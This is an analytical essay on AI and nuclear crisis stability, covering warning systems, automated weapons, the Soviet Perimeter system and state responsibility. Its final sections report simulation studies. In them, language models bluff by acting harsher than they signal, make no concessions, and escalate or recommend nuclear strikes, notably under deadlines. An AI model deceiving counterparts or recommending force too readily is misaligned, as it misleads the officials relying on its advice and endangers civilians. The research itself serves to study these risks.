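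An enemy could also attack the warning system by hacking it, spoofing it or corrupting its training data. Such attacks can cause a false alarm or hide a real attack, and knowing they are possible makes every reading harder to trust. Conventional weapons can also make warnings harder to trust. In his brief for Erskine's collection, Zala argues that AI will arrive when precise conventional missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons are already making nuclear deterrence more fragile, because they can threaten nuclear forces or the satellites that watch over them. If a satellite goes silent in a crisis, officers have to decide within minutes whether it has broken down or somebody has destroyed it.

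AI can mislead even without enemy interference. Depp and Scharre give the example of software that detects a missile being fuelled. If the software labels this "fueling", an analyst may look for more information. The label "preparing to launch" would add a conclusion about intentions that the images do not support.

In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) sees much hype in this field and cites an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a rival's pursuit of superintelligent AI could create an opportunity for a disarming preventive strike. The motive for such a strike would be a coming shift in power, as in Copeland's account of 1914, so better warning and longer deadlines would do little to remove it.

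### How AI could give leaders more time

The same techniques could make alarms more reliable. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or look for odd patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest a fault. Detecting faults could be especially valuable because faulty equipment has caused several past false alarms.

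In the worked example, software that cut false alarms to a tenth would raise the probability that a given alarm is real from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. This would spare leaders many frights, but it would still be a terrible basis for a launch. It also wouldn't show why a missile had been launched. Agahi points out that officers need to understand the political situation to distinguish an attack from a test, and the software may not account for it.

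Horowitz suggests that faster detection could also give leaders more time to decide. If software recognised a launch two minutes sooner, a president with six minutes to decide would have eight, and could use them to wait for the radar or call the other capital. But governments might use the extra time to speed up the response instead of leaving it to the people deciding. Schelling noted a related problem in 1958, that some improvements to warning systems would lead governments to choose settings that produced more false alarms.

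AI could also help forces survive. Zala suggests using it to plan evasive manoeuvres during an attack and to spot unusual patterns that might reveal a threat to hidden forces. Both uses could make a state more confident that it could retaliate. Horowitz notes that uncrewed submarines or aircraft could stay out for months, which might help countries with few nuclear weapons. Depp and Scharre oppose putting nuclear weapons on such craft because operators can lose contact with them. In 2017 a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver after its operators lost contact with it.

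Surviving weapons are of little use if nobody can send them an order. A leader who expects communications to fail after the first explosions has a reason to give the order beforehand, so networks that can detect an intrusion or route messages around damage would ease that pressure. It is hard to know how good the present networks are. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examined a US Strategic Command instruction under which one airborne link to the missile fields counts as fully satisfactory if it works 99 per cent of the time in tests, and as unacceptable below 96 per cent. He argues that such tests may overstate how well the system would work in war, and that the military has not made public how it would measure the reliability of AI in the network. In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of the command, told Congress that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once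 in 27 months but could not really explain why the system worked so well.

Horowitz concludes the result will depend largely on how secure each state already feels. The more confident a state is that it could retaliate, the less reason it has to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted than the United States to automate their response. This seems right, and it means that a state that uses AI to hunt for a weaker rival's missiles may push that rival towards the most dangerous uses of AI. Horowitz admits there is still too little evidence to test these predictions.

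### Where things stood in 2026

Depp and Scharre argued in a 2024 article that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient, but that careless automation could be catastrophic. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), they reviewed that argument and judged that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI a low priority. Some work continued, such as protecting nuclear communications from cyberattack, but the department was concentrating its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran. Scharre and Depp also saw modest progress towards agreement on human control of nuclear weapons.

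That is only partly reassuring, because conventional uses of AI can also make a nuclear crisis less stable. In a 2026 study for the British Foreign Office, the research institute RAND Europe examined non-nuclear command systems and described the current balance of trends as "potentially destabilising". Command systems that are spread out and can survive damage may strengthen deterrence. But armed forces increasingly depend on commercial satellites, cloud services and undersea cables, and they face pressure to decide faster with software they do not fully understand. RAND warns that a state unsure whether its command system and retaliatory forces would survive an attack may have an incentive to strike first.

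RAND also found that new technology may do more to disrupt an enemy's command system than to give anyone control of events. Jamming, cyberattacks and attacks on satellites are relatively easy to carry out and hard to trace. A government may therefore lose part of its picture of a crisis without knowing who is responsible, or whether anyone is. RAND was judging the direction of several trends and did not estimate how likely they are to lead to war. It recommends, among other things, reliable channels for governments to contact each other during an incident, so that each can explain what it is doing before the other has to guess.

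## Delegating the response to a machine

If officials will have only seconds to respond to an attack, they can decide on the response beforehand and leave a machine to carry it out. Officials who automate self-defence in this way have to finish looking for peaceful alternatives before the attack.

### From sensor to response

Navies have used such systems for decades. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) gives the example of the Phalanx, a last-ditch defence gun on US Navy ships. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last five kilometres to a ship in about 17 seconds. In automatic mode, the gun's radar detects the missile, a computer checks its speed and course against stored criteria, and the gun fires if they match. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, is another example. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*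 (Roscini, 2026) describes it as an autonomous system that uses limited AI to analyse threats, decide on interceptions and time the launches.

Engineers and officers still make the important choices, but they make them in peacetime, when they write the criteria for using force. Once a commander switches the system to automatic, those criteria become a decision to use force whenever an event fits them. The commander may know little about the reasons behind them. A supervisor monitoring the system can still stop the gun in principle, but would have 17 seconds to notice the alert, doubt it and find a good enough reason to overrule it.

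### Can a rule satisfy last resort in advance?

A government can meet the last-resort requirement in advance if its rule for automated responses covers only situations in which it already knows that no peaceful alternative could work. A missile attack in progress is one such situation, because negotiation cannot stop a missile in flight, and shooting at it does not prevent anyone from negotiating afterwards.

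Roscini doubts that programmers could turn necessity and proportionality into code, because both are abstract and depend heavily on context. This is a strong objection to a machine that would judge whether force is necessary. It matters less for a missile interceptor, because officials have already made that judgement for one narrow kind of event, and the machine only has to recognise the event. A rule to fire on any "hostile" ship, by contrast, leaves the machine to work out what counts as hostile.

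Mistakes will happen even with a narrow trigger, so the harm depends largely on what the response does. Suppose a navy has 50 automated vessels and each meets 20 foreign ships a month, for a total of 12,000 encounters a year. If the software mistakes a harmless encounter for an attack once in 10,000 times, the navy will respond to an imaginary attack about once a year. That mistake would do little harm if the response were a radio warning, but it could start a war if the response were a torpedo.

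Firing at whoever launched a missile is also harder to justify than firing at the missile. A strike on the launcher protects people only if more missiles are coming, and a radar cannot show whether they are. The launch may have been an accident, which a phone call might confirm.

A reversible response leaves more room for that decision. A cyber defence program that blocks suspicious traffic can let it through again minutes later, but if it wipes the computers sending the traffic, it cannot undo the damage, and attackers often work through other people's computers.

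Even a sensible rule for retaliation can become outdated. On 27 October 1962, after a U-2 was shot down over Cuba, Kennedy held back the retaliation he had already approved. He had Khrushchev's offers of the past two days to consider. An automatic system could have attacked the missile site that afternoon, since its designers might have programmed it to detect the loss of an aircraft but probably not to identify a promising letter from Moscow.

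Officials who write a rule in peacetime can consult lawyers and may set a higher threshold for using force than a frightened officer would apply. They can also program an uncrewed vehicle not to fire until it has been hit, because nobody is aboard.

### How two defensive systems can start a fight

*Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) discusses a scenario from a New York Times blog in which Estonian and Russian soldiers patrol their border with armed robots. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle. The Russian robot classifies the shots as an attack, and in less than a second the robots on both sides fire, leaving a dozen soldiers dead or injured.

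Deeks has since described a hypothetical case in which fighting starts without anyone making a mistake. State A's underwater vehicles approach State B's and inspect them with active sonar. B's vehicles jam the sonar, as they were trained to do. A's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. B's vehicles defend themselves against anything that shoots towards them, so they sink A's with missiles. Each government may have tested its own vehicles carefully, but neither tested them against the other's.

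In a simple model of how such an exchange can escalate, each system responds with a fixed multiple of the force it has just met. If the multiple is 1.2 for A and 1.1 for B, each full round multiplies the violence by 1.32, and after ten rounds it is about 16 times as intense as at the start. If B's multiple is 0.7 instead, each round multiplies the violence by 0.84, and after ten rounds it has fallen to about a sixth of its starting level. Real weapons do not allow such smooth adjustment, since sinking a vessel, for example, is always a severe act. But the model suggests that one state can sometimes stop the spiral alone by making its own responses mild enough.

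Experts in a tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution similarly concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refused or cheated, according to Breaking Defense (2024). The existing rules for avoiding collisions at sea and in the air are ambiguous for such craft or do not apply to them.

Cyber exchanges could be faster still. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, argues that defenders must keep people out of the loop because attackers use automated tools, even though this raises the risk of escalation. The argument is convincing for blocking an attack but much less so for counter-attacking, which can usually wait. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped around a trillion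 dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, and stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody has the authority to suspend cyberattacks between two hostile states.

Automated systems may also be bad at stopping. Burgess Laird warned in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that a weapon programmed to exploit every opening could attack when the other side slowed down to make room for diplomacy. The pause that Rusk wanted in 1962, so that both powers could step back, would not restrain such a weapon.

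### RAND's wargame and later tests

Laird also contributed to *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report describing an early wargame on these questions. The wargame set China against the United States and its allies in a future East Asia where both sides had many autonomous systems. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, the United States began by cutting a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI planning system, which had little effect. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched.

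Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew. If the game had continued, the American side would have considered attacking China's carriers.

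RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. The Foundation's account puts more weight on confusion about what China's AI was doing, and on a feeling that attacking an uncrewed craft was not very serious. Losses of uncrewed craft accumulated until the American and Japanese side deliberately sank a crewed submarine, causing the first deaths. This is a useful corrective to Lin-Greenberg's wargames, in which teams that lost one drone showed restraint.

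RAND thought escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, which was roughly how the United States and Japan operated in its game. It was most likely when machines made the decisions and people were at risk, as on the Chinese side. But the safer approach left China with the initiative, and a government that fears losing the initiative may give its own machines more authority. The players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, so switching to automatic could itself become a step in a crisis.

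This was only one game, and other players might have fought it differently. *Algorithmic Stability* describes a better-controlled test from early 2023, when the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran randomised crisis simulations to see how players would respond to different levels of AI in a rival's forces. The level had no observable effect on their strategy, and they generally tried to combine several instruments of power. That is mildly reassuring about how people react to a rival's AI, but it is little guide to what happens when two automated systems meet at sea, where people may not get the chance to react.

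### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to retaliate after a nuclear attack had killed its leaders. Most public knowledge of it comes from interviews with people who had worked on it. Blair (1993) used such interviews in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, and American officials confirmed key details. In a crisis, the general staff would send a message containing part of the launch codes to a radio station in a bunker south of Moscow, which allowed the station to act alone. If its equipment then detected a loss of contact with the general staff and nuclear explosions nearby, the station would send a launch order to special rockets. These would fly over the missile fields for half an hour, transmitting the order directly to the nuclear missiles, which could launch without their local crews.

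American intelligence tracked a test of Perimeter on 13 November 1984. A rocket launched from Kapustin Yar relayed the launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to Kamchatka. The system entered service in 1985, according to a Wired article based on an interview with the former Soviet colonel Valery Yarynich and summarised in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. According to the blog Russian Defense Policy, General Viktor Yesin later said that Perimeter still worked and had even improved. He added that Russia would have few missiles left for it to launch after an American first strike.

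Accounts differ on whether a person could refuse to launch under Perimeter. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out mechanical procedures and that the rest was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz call the system semi-autonomous and write that it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. If they are right, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but left the final decision to a person who was cut off from everyone else and had good reason to think that Moscow had been destroyed.

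In a passage of the Wired article quoted by WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another insider said that Perimeter was also meant to restrain Soviet leaders. Leaders who were sure of retaliation even after their own deaths would not need to launch on a doubtful warning. The argument is serious because automating the last step could give people more time to assess the warning, but this works only if leaders trust the system enough to wait.

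Delegating the response to a machine also creates a new way for a war to start by accident. An older RAND paper lists a false indication of attack from "Dead Hand" as one of three main scenarios for unintended nuclear war. Blair thought that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a nuclear crisis.

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own "dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically. They worried that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to order retaliation before an attack destroyed the leadership or its communications. They argued that with an automated system in place, an attacker would know retaliation was coming anyway.

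American submarines weaken this argument, because a first strike could not easily destroy them. The order to fire might still not reach them, but a president can prepare for that by authorising commanders in advance to fire without it. Blair reported that American commanders had such authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, for conditions similar to those that trigger Perimeter. He wanted presidents to revoke it. A commander, like a machine, could launch by mistake, but could at least ask whether the explosions were really an attack.

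Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, reject automated launch for NATO countries because of the risks of malfunction, hacking and automation bias. They would rather strengthen the forces that must survive a first strike.

### How giving up a choice can strengthen a threat

A government might also automate nuclear weapons to get its way in a crisis. Nuclear threats against another nuclear power are hard to believe, because carrying them out would be close to suicide. Strategists compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can win, because only the other driver can then prevent the crash.

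Suppose State A threatens a nuclear strike if State B crosses a line. B would gain 10 by crossing and lose 100 in a nuclear war. If B thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that A's leader would carry out the threat, the expected loss from crossing is 5, so B crosses. If A hands the decision to a machine that B thinks has a 20 per cent chance of firing, the expected loss rises to 20 and B holds back. A's threat is more effective with the machine because A can no longer reconsider.

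This assumes that the machine never fires if B obeys. If B thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that it will fire by mistake anyway, B's expected loss is 15 from obeying but only 10 from crossing (20 minus the gain of 10), so B is better off crossing. B's incentive to obey depends on the difference between the two risks, so an unreliable machine can make a threat both more dangerous and less effective.

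In September 2023, Schwartz and Horowitz asked 800 members of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces there with missiles or aircraft. Some read that Putin would make the final decision, others that an AI system would launch automatically. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the others did. Among them, 20 per cent strongly opposed a NATO attack, compared with 11 per cent of the others.

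The other two experiments gave less consistent results. In February 2024 about 1,060 people read a scenario that no longer said outright that a computer would make the final decision. They again found the automated threat more credible, but it did not make them significantly more willing to back down. In October 2024 the researchers surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who each read both versions. Their support for crossing the line was about nine points lower under the automated threat, even though they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimate for the machine, or thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Reading both versions may also have prompted some MPs to answer differently.

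In the first experiment, automation also raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by about 13 points, even if NATO obeyed. By the reasoning above, this should cancel the extra pressure to obey, because the danger rose by about the same amount whether or not NATO crossed the line. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident might instead encourage a country to back down. That would make sense if backing down persuaded Russia to turn the machine off.

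Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have trouble proving this because it would not want to share its code and its rivals would know it had a reason to bluff. If its leader kept an off switch, its rivals might expect him to use it. Without one, he could not stop the launch even if the other side made an acceptable offer an hour later.

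### Who answers for a machine's mistake

Lawyers disagree about how to judge a state whose system uses force by mistake. In Deeks's simplest case, State A's armed underwater vehicles malfunction and sink two of State B's warships, which were passing lawfully through A's waters.

Deeks tentatively favours asking whether A acted in good faith and reasonably, though she accepts that the UN Charter could be read as making A responsible however careful it had been. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be responsible if it was mistaken about being under attack, and several other governments seemed to agree. Under Deeks's standard, A could escape responsibility by showing that it had trained and tested the vehicles properly. She wants the testing to include attempts to hack the system and trials against rival systems.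 The two states whose vehicles fought over sonar and jamming would probably fail her standard, because they should have expected such an encounter.

Most writers on the subject think that a state breaks the Charter's ban on force only if it meant to use force. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, would require neither intent nor negligence, only that a reasonable state would have foreseen the result. He imagines a state planting an AI cyber weapon in a nuclear facility's isolated network. The state takes reasonable steps to contain the weapon, but a technician accidentally releases it onto the internet. Deeks's standard might excuse the state, but Buchan would hold it responsible for the damage abroad because such an escape was foreseeable despite the precautions.

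Katie Johnston, by contrast, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (International Law Studies, vol. 107, 2026) that even fully autonomous AI leaves the framework for resorting to force largely unchanged, although lawyers will have to consider what "imminence" means for such systems. Whether a use of force counts as an armed attack depends on how grave it is, not on who or what decided on it or whether the decision was a mistake. Governments already tend to judge cyber operations this way. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) names Australia, Estonia, France and the United States among those that look mainly at the consequences.

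Johnston and Deeks can both be right, because they answer different questions. The loss of two warships may count as an armed attack, which would allow B to defend itself, even if A made a reasonable mistake and bears less responsibility for it. But B may use force only if it is necessary. If A admits the error at once and switches off its vehicles, B has little reason to fight.

B may not believe A, since a state that had attacked on purpose could also call the attack an accident. In a related case, where a rival has corrupted the vehicles' training data, Deeks suggests that the state whose vehicles fired might have to give the victim access to technical evidence of what went wrong. Such evidence would be more convincing than an apology, provided the state could produce it before the victim retaliated.

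## What language models choose in simulated crises

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are much more likely to advise on a war than to start one. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, says that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". But armed forces already use these models to prepare advice, and a government might stop looking for alternatives too soon if a model recommends force too readily. To test whether models do this, researchers give a model the role of leader or adviser in an invented crisis and record what it chooses.

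### The experiments of 2024 and 2025

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an influential early test in which language models governed invented countries. They tested five models separately, with one model governing every country in a given simulation. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the countries responded to one another over 14 simulated days by choosing from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to starting a war. All five models were prone to sudden escalation, and the researchers found no pattern that would have let them predict it. In rare cases, the escalation went as far as nuclear use.

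In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed significantly with the scenario.

Later work showed that the models' choices depend heavily on the set-up. *Managing Escalation* found that two simple interventions curbed escalation in one model. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted Rivera's design to realistic conflict regions and used it to study legal and moral risks as well as escalation.

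### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play a longer game. Two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, confront each other over territory, minerals or prestige. One has more nuclear weapons and the other has a larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

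On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could be different. Both players moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions were eight concessions, a return to the positions before the crisis, and 21 steps of escalation, from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

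Payne could measure bluffing because the simulation separated signals from actions. Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions roughly matched their signals almost three-quarters of the time, and Gemini's did half the time. Claude's signals were mostly accurate when it chose mild actions. But 70 per cent of its actions in the middle of the ladder, around the nuclear threshold, were harsher than it had announced, which made its signals unreliable where a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

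The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of four levels of escalation. Each model has 14 results, because a game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

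No model chose any of the eight concessions in these games, even when it was losing. None made an offer like Kennedy's to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, which helped end the Cuban missile crisis. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices.

Threats rarely worked either. Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the other side de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 per cent of them.

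### What the 95 per cent refers to

News outlets repeated the figure of 95 per cent, which came from the 20 of 21 games in which both sides made nuclear signals. These signals could be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration". Tom's Guide's *We're doomed*, however, reported that AIs launched nuclear weapons "95% of the time".

Some of the confusion comes from Payne's own paper, which also states that 95 per cent of games saw tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to signalling in its headline but quotes Payne on nuclear use. Payne's band for tactical use covers everything from 450 upwards on his scale, including two threats. In one, a state targets major cities and demands surrender, and in the other it gives a final warning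 before a strategic strike. A game could therefore count towards the 95 per cent figure for tactical use, and towards the tactical column in the table, without anyone firing a nuclear weapon. The signalling figure is sound, but the share of games with a nuclear strike may be below 95 per cent.

The share of games in which a model used nuclear weapons does not show how often it chose them. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on an online forum, points out that actions at or above the tactical nuclear level made up at most 11 per cent of any model's moves. Moves this rare can still appear in most games. If each of the two players made such a move at random one time in ten, the chance of at least one in a 15-turn game would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent.

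Another mistake appears in the newsletter *Import AI 446*, where Clark (2026) wrote that the models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans in the same scenarios. Payne's study had no human players to compare them with.

### Accidents that only escalate

Payne also programmed the game to produce accidents. Whenever a player chose a nuclear action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with an action up to three steps higher. The chance was greater if the model had judged the risk of miscalculation to be high. Only the player that had the accident knew it was unintended.

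Payne used accidents to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action and technical failure. Real failures can also make a state do less than it intended, as when an order never arrives, but Payne's accidents only made the crisis worse. They happened in 86 per cent of games, and 46 times in total according to the forum post.

Accidents caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars in the tournament. GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action both times, a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war, in a scenario where, according to the instructions, the side striking first would probably survive. The 14 per cent for GPT-5.2 in the table therefore comes entirely from the accident rule, though some of the paper's footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen the all-out attack.

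The forum post fairly objects to Payne's contrast between Claude, which never went beyond threatening strategic war, and GPT-5.2, which he calls willing to wage it. Ten of Claude's games peaked at a strategic nuclear threat, and an accidental escalation of two steps would have turned any of those threats into a strategic war, so Claude may just have been luckier.

### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when time was short, which is the result that matters most for last resort. Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. In the open-ended games, the median of GPT-5.2's highest action was 175, which stands for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In the games with deadlines it was 900, midway between threatening the enemy's cities and giving a final warning. Replacing the two accidental wars with the actions GPT-5.2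 had chosen would lower the second figure to roughly 790, still far above 175.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six results from open-ended games and in all eight from games with a deadline. If the type of game made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur only about three times in 1,000. That calculation treats the results as independent, but two of the six open-ended results come from one game that GPT-5.2 played against itself.

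In one of the deadline games, the players competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind at the start of the last turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

The deadlines may not have caused all of the change, because the scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming. One involved the threat of an enemy nuclear attack within hours, and another the threat that the player's regime would be destroyed. The open-ended scenarios were about alliances and prestige. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. But he reports that GPT-5.2 had de-escalated in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, before he enforced its deadline, so the deadline probably mattered. Separating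 the effects would require running each scenario many times with and without a time limit.

The rules set the deadlines in Payne's game, but in a real crisis a deadline is often a claim someone makes to argue for acting. General Taylor told Kennedy on 20 October 1962 that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles in Cuba, and he was wrong. A good adviser would have asked whether the deadline was real. GPT-5.2 had no reason to ask that in the mineral game, so its choice there is weak evidence of how it would treat a deadline asserted by a general.

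### Why concessions lost games

The scoring also helps explain why the models made no concessions. On each turn, the player that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points ended the game. A player that conceded while its opponent escalated therefore moved closer to defeat.

Fearon's bargaining range exists because war destroys things that both sides could have kept. Fighting in Payne's game wore down both armies, but the side ahead on territory won regardless of losses. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so there was no settlement that both would have preferred to fighting. The instructions also discouraged compromise. In the alliance scenario, for example, they warned that backing down would drive partners to side with the rival.

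Even so, the rules did not force the models to use nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat within 16 turns.

The scoring also does not explain well why the models never made even a symbolic concession. The smallest concession was only five points below the return to pre-crisis positions on a scale that went up to 1,000, so it would have given up almost no territory. Yet the models chose the return 45 times. They could not see the numbers, and the word "concession" may have made them less likely to choose even a symbolic one.

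### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, with no opponent or score. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, and international relations experts wrote the scenarios. Seventy-six concerned escalation, and the rest concerned arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to stop other states from getting them. The researchers put different countries in the decision-maker's role and varied some of the wording, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

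In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The two nuclear options together made up between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of a model's answers. Both of those models are Chinese. Nearly all of the nuclear recommendations were for threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2 per cent or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

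A model can be cautious on average and still produce the most extreme recommendations. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose not to escalate in 58 per cent of answers, more often than any other model, but it also had the highest rate of nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent.

The models often answered the same prompt differently. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation comes from the test, because the researchers used a setting that lets a model vary its answers and shuffled the options each time. But an official who asks a chatbot for advice will usually ask only once. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five on a particular question, that official has an 80 per cent chance of not seeing the recommendation, while asking five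 times would give a 67 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

A model that answers consistently is not necessarily restrained. Gemini gave the same answer all five times on 72 per cent of escalation prompts, the highest rate of any model, and also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Countries and framing

The models' answers differed greatly depending on which country they were advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose nuclear options in an average of 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Every model except Claude chose nuclear options most often for North Korea.

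This could reflect a prejudice the models picked up in training or accurate information about each country's policy. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right. Either way, a model that predicts nuclear threats from a rival might also rate peaceful alternatives as less promising. The benchmark did not test this, because its questions were about what each country should do, not what its rivals should expect from it.

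Framing had a smaller effect. When the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response, the share of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. When the sentences mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly.

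Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. An arms agreement can remove a reason for war before any crisis begins, so testing only for escalation would miss part of what the principle of last resort requires.

### What the options left out

The benchmark's options did not include offering a deal with conditions, consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for more intelligence, all of which a government might do when looking for an alternative to war. "No escalation" had to cover everything from doing nothing to opening talks.

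Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of the fixed list of options by repeating a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 answers on other subjects. When they did, they usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to one of them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. A researcher who saw only the original answers might have concluded that some of these models opposed an agreement that they would have accepted on certain terms.

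The experts who wrote the scenarios could match most of the new proposals to one of the original options, so the check does not overturn the main results. But neither this benchmark nor Payne's game tested whether a model would try a peaceful measure with a stated chance of success before fighting. That would be a more direct test of last resort. Researchers could vary the chance of success and the harm caused by delay, as in the earlier worked example, to find the point at which a model chooses force over talks.

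### The same question in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked models for one decision in a fictional contest over a mineral between Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, and Beta, which does not. After nine scripted rounds of rising pressure, the model had to advise Alpha on its move in the tenth and last. A nuclear launch would destroy Beta and win the game, with no possibility of retaliation. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected to win, and left civilians and ethics out of the prompt.

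Alpha was losing badly in one version, level in another and far ahead in the third. Touchent tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of five models launched, with the English figure first and the Japanese second.

| Model | Alpha losing | Alpha level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
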